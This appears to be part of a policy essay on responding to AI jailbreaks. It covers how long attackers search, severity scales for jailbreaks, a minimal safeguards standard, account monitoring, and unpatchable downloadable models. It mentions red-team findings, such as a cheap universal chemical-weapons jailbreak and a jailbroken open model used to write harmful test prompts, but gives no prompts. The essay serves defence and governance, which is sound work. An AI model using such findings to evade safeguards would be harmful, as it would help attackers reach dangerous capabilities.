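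### Why one jailbreak is a poor reason to withdraw a model

If the pool is dense, whether a model passes a test of "no jailbreaks" depends mostly on how long people search, so a developer could improve its chances of passing by inviting less testing. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes an average of 200 hours. Testers who stop after 40 hours have an 82% chance of finding nothing, but if they continue for 1,000 hours, that chance falls below 1%.

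Fable 5 might have failed such a test before its release. The UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank, which cites Anthropic's documentation. Every other model might fail too. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Like Spring's argument about software, the proof doesn't show how long an attacker would have to search.

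If American researchers could find another jailbreak in a few days after the fix, then by the government's reasoning foreign adversaries could too, and Fable 5 would have been nearly as dangerous on 1 July as on 12 June. Lifting the controls made sense only if the jailbreak was less serious than officials had feared, if Anthropic's other commitments reduced the risk, or if the government had used the time to protect its own systems.

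If a jailbreak let unskilled people shut down power grids, waiting even a few days for a patch could do far more harm than withdrawing the model. Withdrawal also stops every jailbreak on the company's servers at once, including those nobody has reported. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set out in law.

CNAS recommends matching the response to the danger. The government could ask for a patch, then broader changes to the safeguards, then identity checks, and cut off public access only in the worst cases. The Atlantic Council analysis would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", with emergency orders expiring after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence. Requiring ongoing harm seems too strict for a jailbreak that could cause a catastrophe on its first use. The analysis also warns that companies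 may stop telling government testers about problems if their reports can lead to enforcement.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

A graded response needs an agreed way to measure severity. When the controls ended, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
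| Breadth | It works for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already available online |

In a fuller draft, Anthropic added up the scores to place each cyber jailbreak on a five-level scale from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 without further scoring.

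The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same work, the Amazon technique would probably score zero or close to it under this rule.

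Anthropic has an interest in that result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the framework but warn that developers who grade jailbreaks of their own models have a reason to understate them. Resilient Cyber makes a similar objection and would prefer an independent standards group to run the system.

Resilient Cyber also compares the proposal to CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws that inspired it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA stopped basing repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which don't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Anthropic's criteria similarly leave out what the jailbroken model can do where it is installed. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

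Other proposals use different criteria. CNAS includes "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's task. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, bases 40% of its score on how many companies and models a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that works on only one of ten models, from one of five companies, could therefore score at most about 6.7 out of 10, even if that model is by far the most dangerous.

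In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

Anthropic's four criteria describe only the individual jailbreak, so a medium-severity one gets the same score whether finding a replacement after the fix would take an hour or a year. A government deciding whether a patch is enough would also need to know how long that search would take, and could find out by having testers attack the patched model.

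### A minimum standard for every developer

One company's patches also do little good if attackers can use another company's model instead. This is the main argument behind the Minimal Standard for Safeguards that Timm and colleagues published with their test results. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak, an attacker who could use Grok 4.5 would still pay only about $100 to find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons.

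FAR.AI's researchers themselves looked for models that wouldn't refuse. They used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, to write harmful test requests and sample answers. They checked the requests with other downloadable models because the leading companies' models often refused.

An attacker who needs a hacking ability that only the strongest model has must get past that model's safeguards. For tasks that many models can do, the weakest safeguards matter most, because attackers can switch to the model that has them. Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks measures capability gain against the tools attackers already have, so a jailbreak will score lower if another company's model gives the same help without a jailbreak.

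The Minimal Standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found jailbreak within its scope reliably produces usable help. It does not require them to prevent every jailbreak. Its scope is the same kinds of threat as FAR.AI's tests, and a defined set of common techniques and their combinations. Timm and colleagues argue that any leading developer can meet the standard, because several already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly.

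Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that people can easily find jailbreaks the developer could have prevented. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to its answers, which the first version of the standard leaves out. Its developer could also have trained it specifically against the listed techniques, leaving it vulnerable to others. Even so, removing the easiest jailbreaks can greatly lengthen an attacker's search.

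### Catching attackers as well as blocking them

A company that hosts its own model can watch for people who are trying to jailbreak it. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of working, and each failed attempt has a chance q of getting the attacker's account closed. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p/(p + (1 − p)q).

If p is 1% and q is 10%, this is about 9%. Either halving p or doubling q lowers it to about 5%. In the system with a million flaws, halving p would take 500,000 fixes, so better monitoring may give the same protection with far less work.

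However, an attacker with ten accounts would have a 62% chance of success at the original rates. Monitoring therefore works much better when accounts are hard to replace, for example because the company checks its users' identities. Anthropic goes further with Mythos 5 by offering it only to approved organisations, which keeps out most attackers but also many legitimate users.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, and admits that this has hurt customer relations. Closing an attacker's account can prevent further misuse, but the attacker keeps any answers already received.

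Timm and colleagues compare layered safeguards to an aircraft that can land safely after one engine fails. The comparison holds only if the layers don't tend to fail on the same jailbreaks.

### Copies that nobody can patch

The day after the order against Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, according to Lawfare. Z.ai can fix jailbreaks in its next version, but it can't change the copies people already have, so jailbreaks will keep working on those. Attackers can search for jailbreaks in private, without risking an account ban. They can also interfere with the model's calculations directly, and they have no reason to run a safety classifier alongside it.

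Restricting the strongest hosted models can therefore only delay attackers. Lbath and colleagues found that downloadable models took only months to match earlier systems at finding software flaws. Defenders can use those months to fix the software that attackers would target. CNAS similarly suggests that if a jailbreak gives more people the means to carry out cyberattacks, the government should help protect the systems they are likely to attack.
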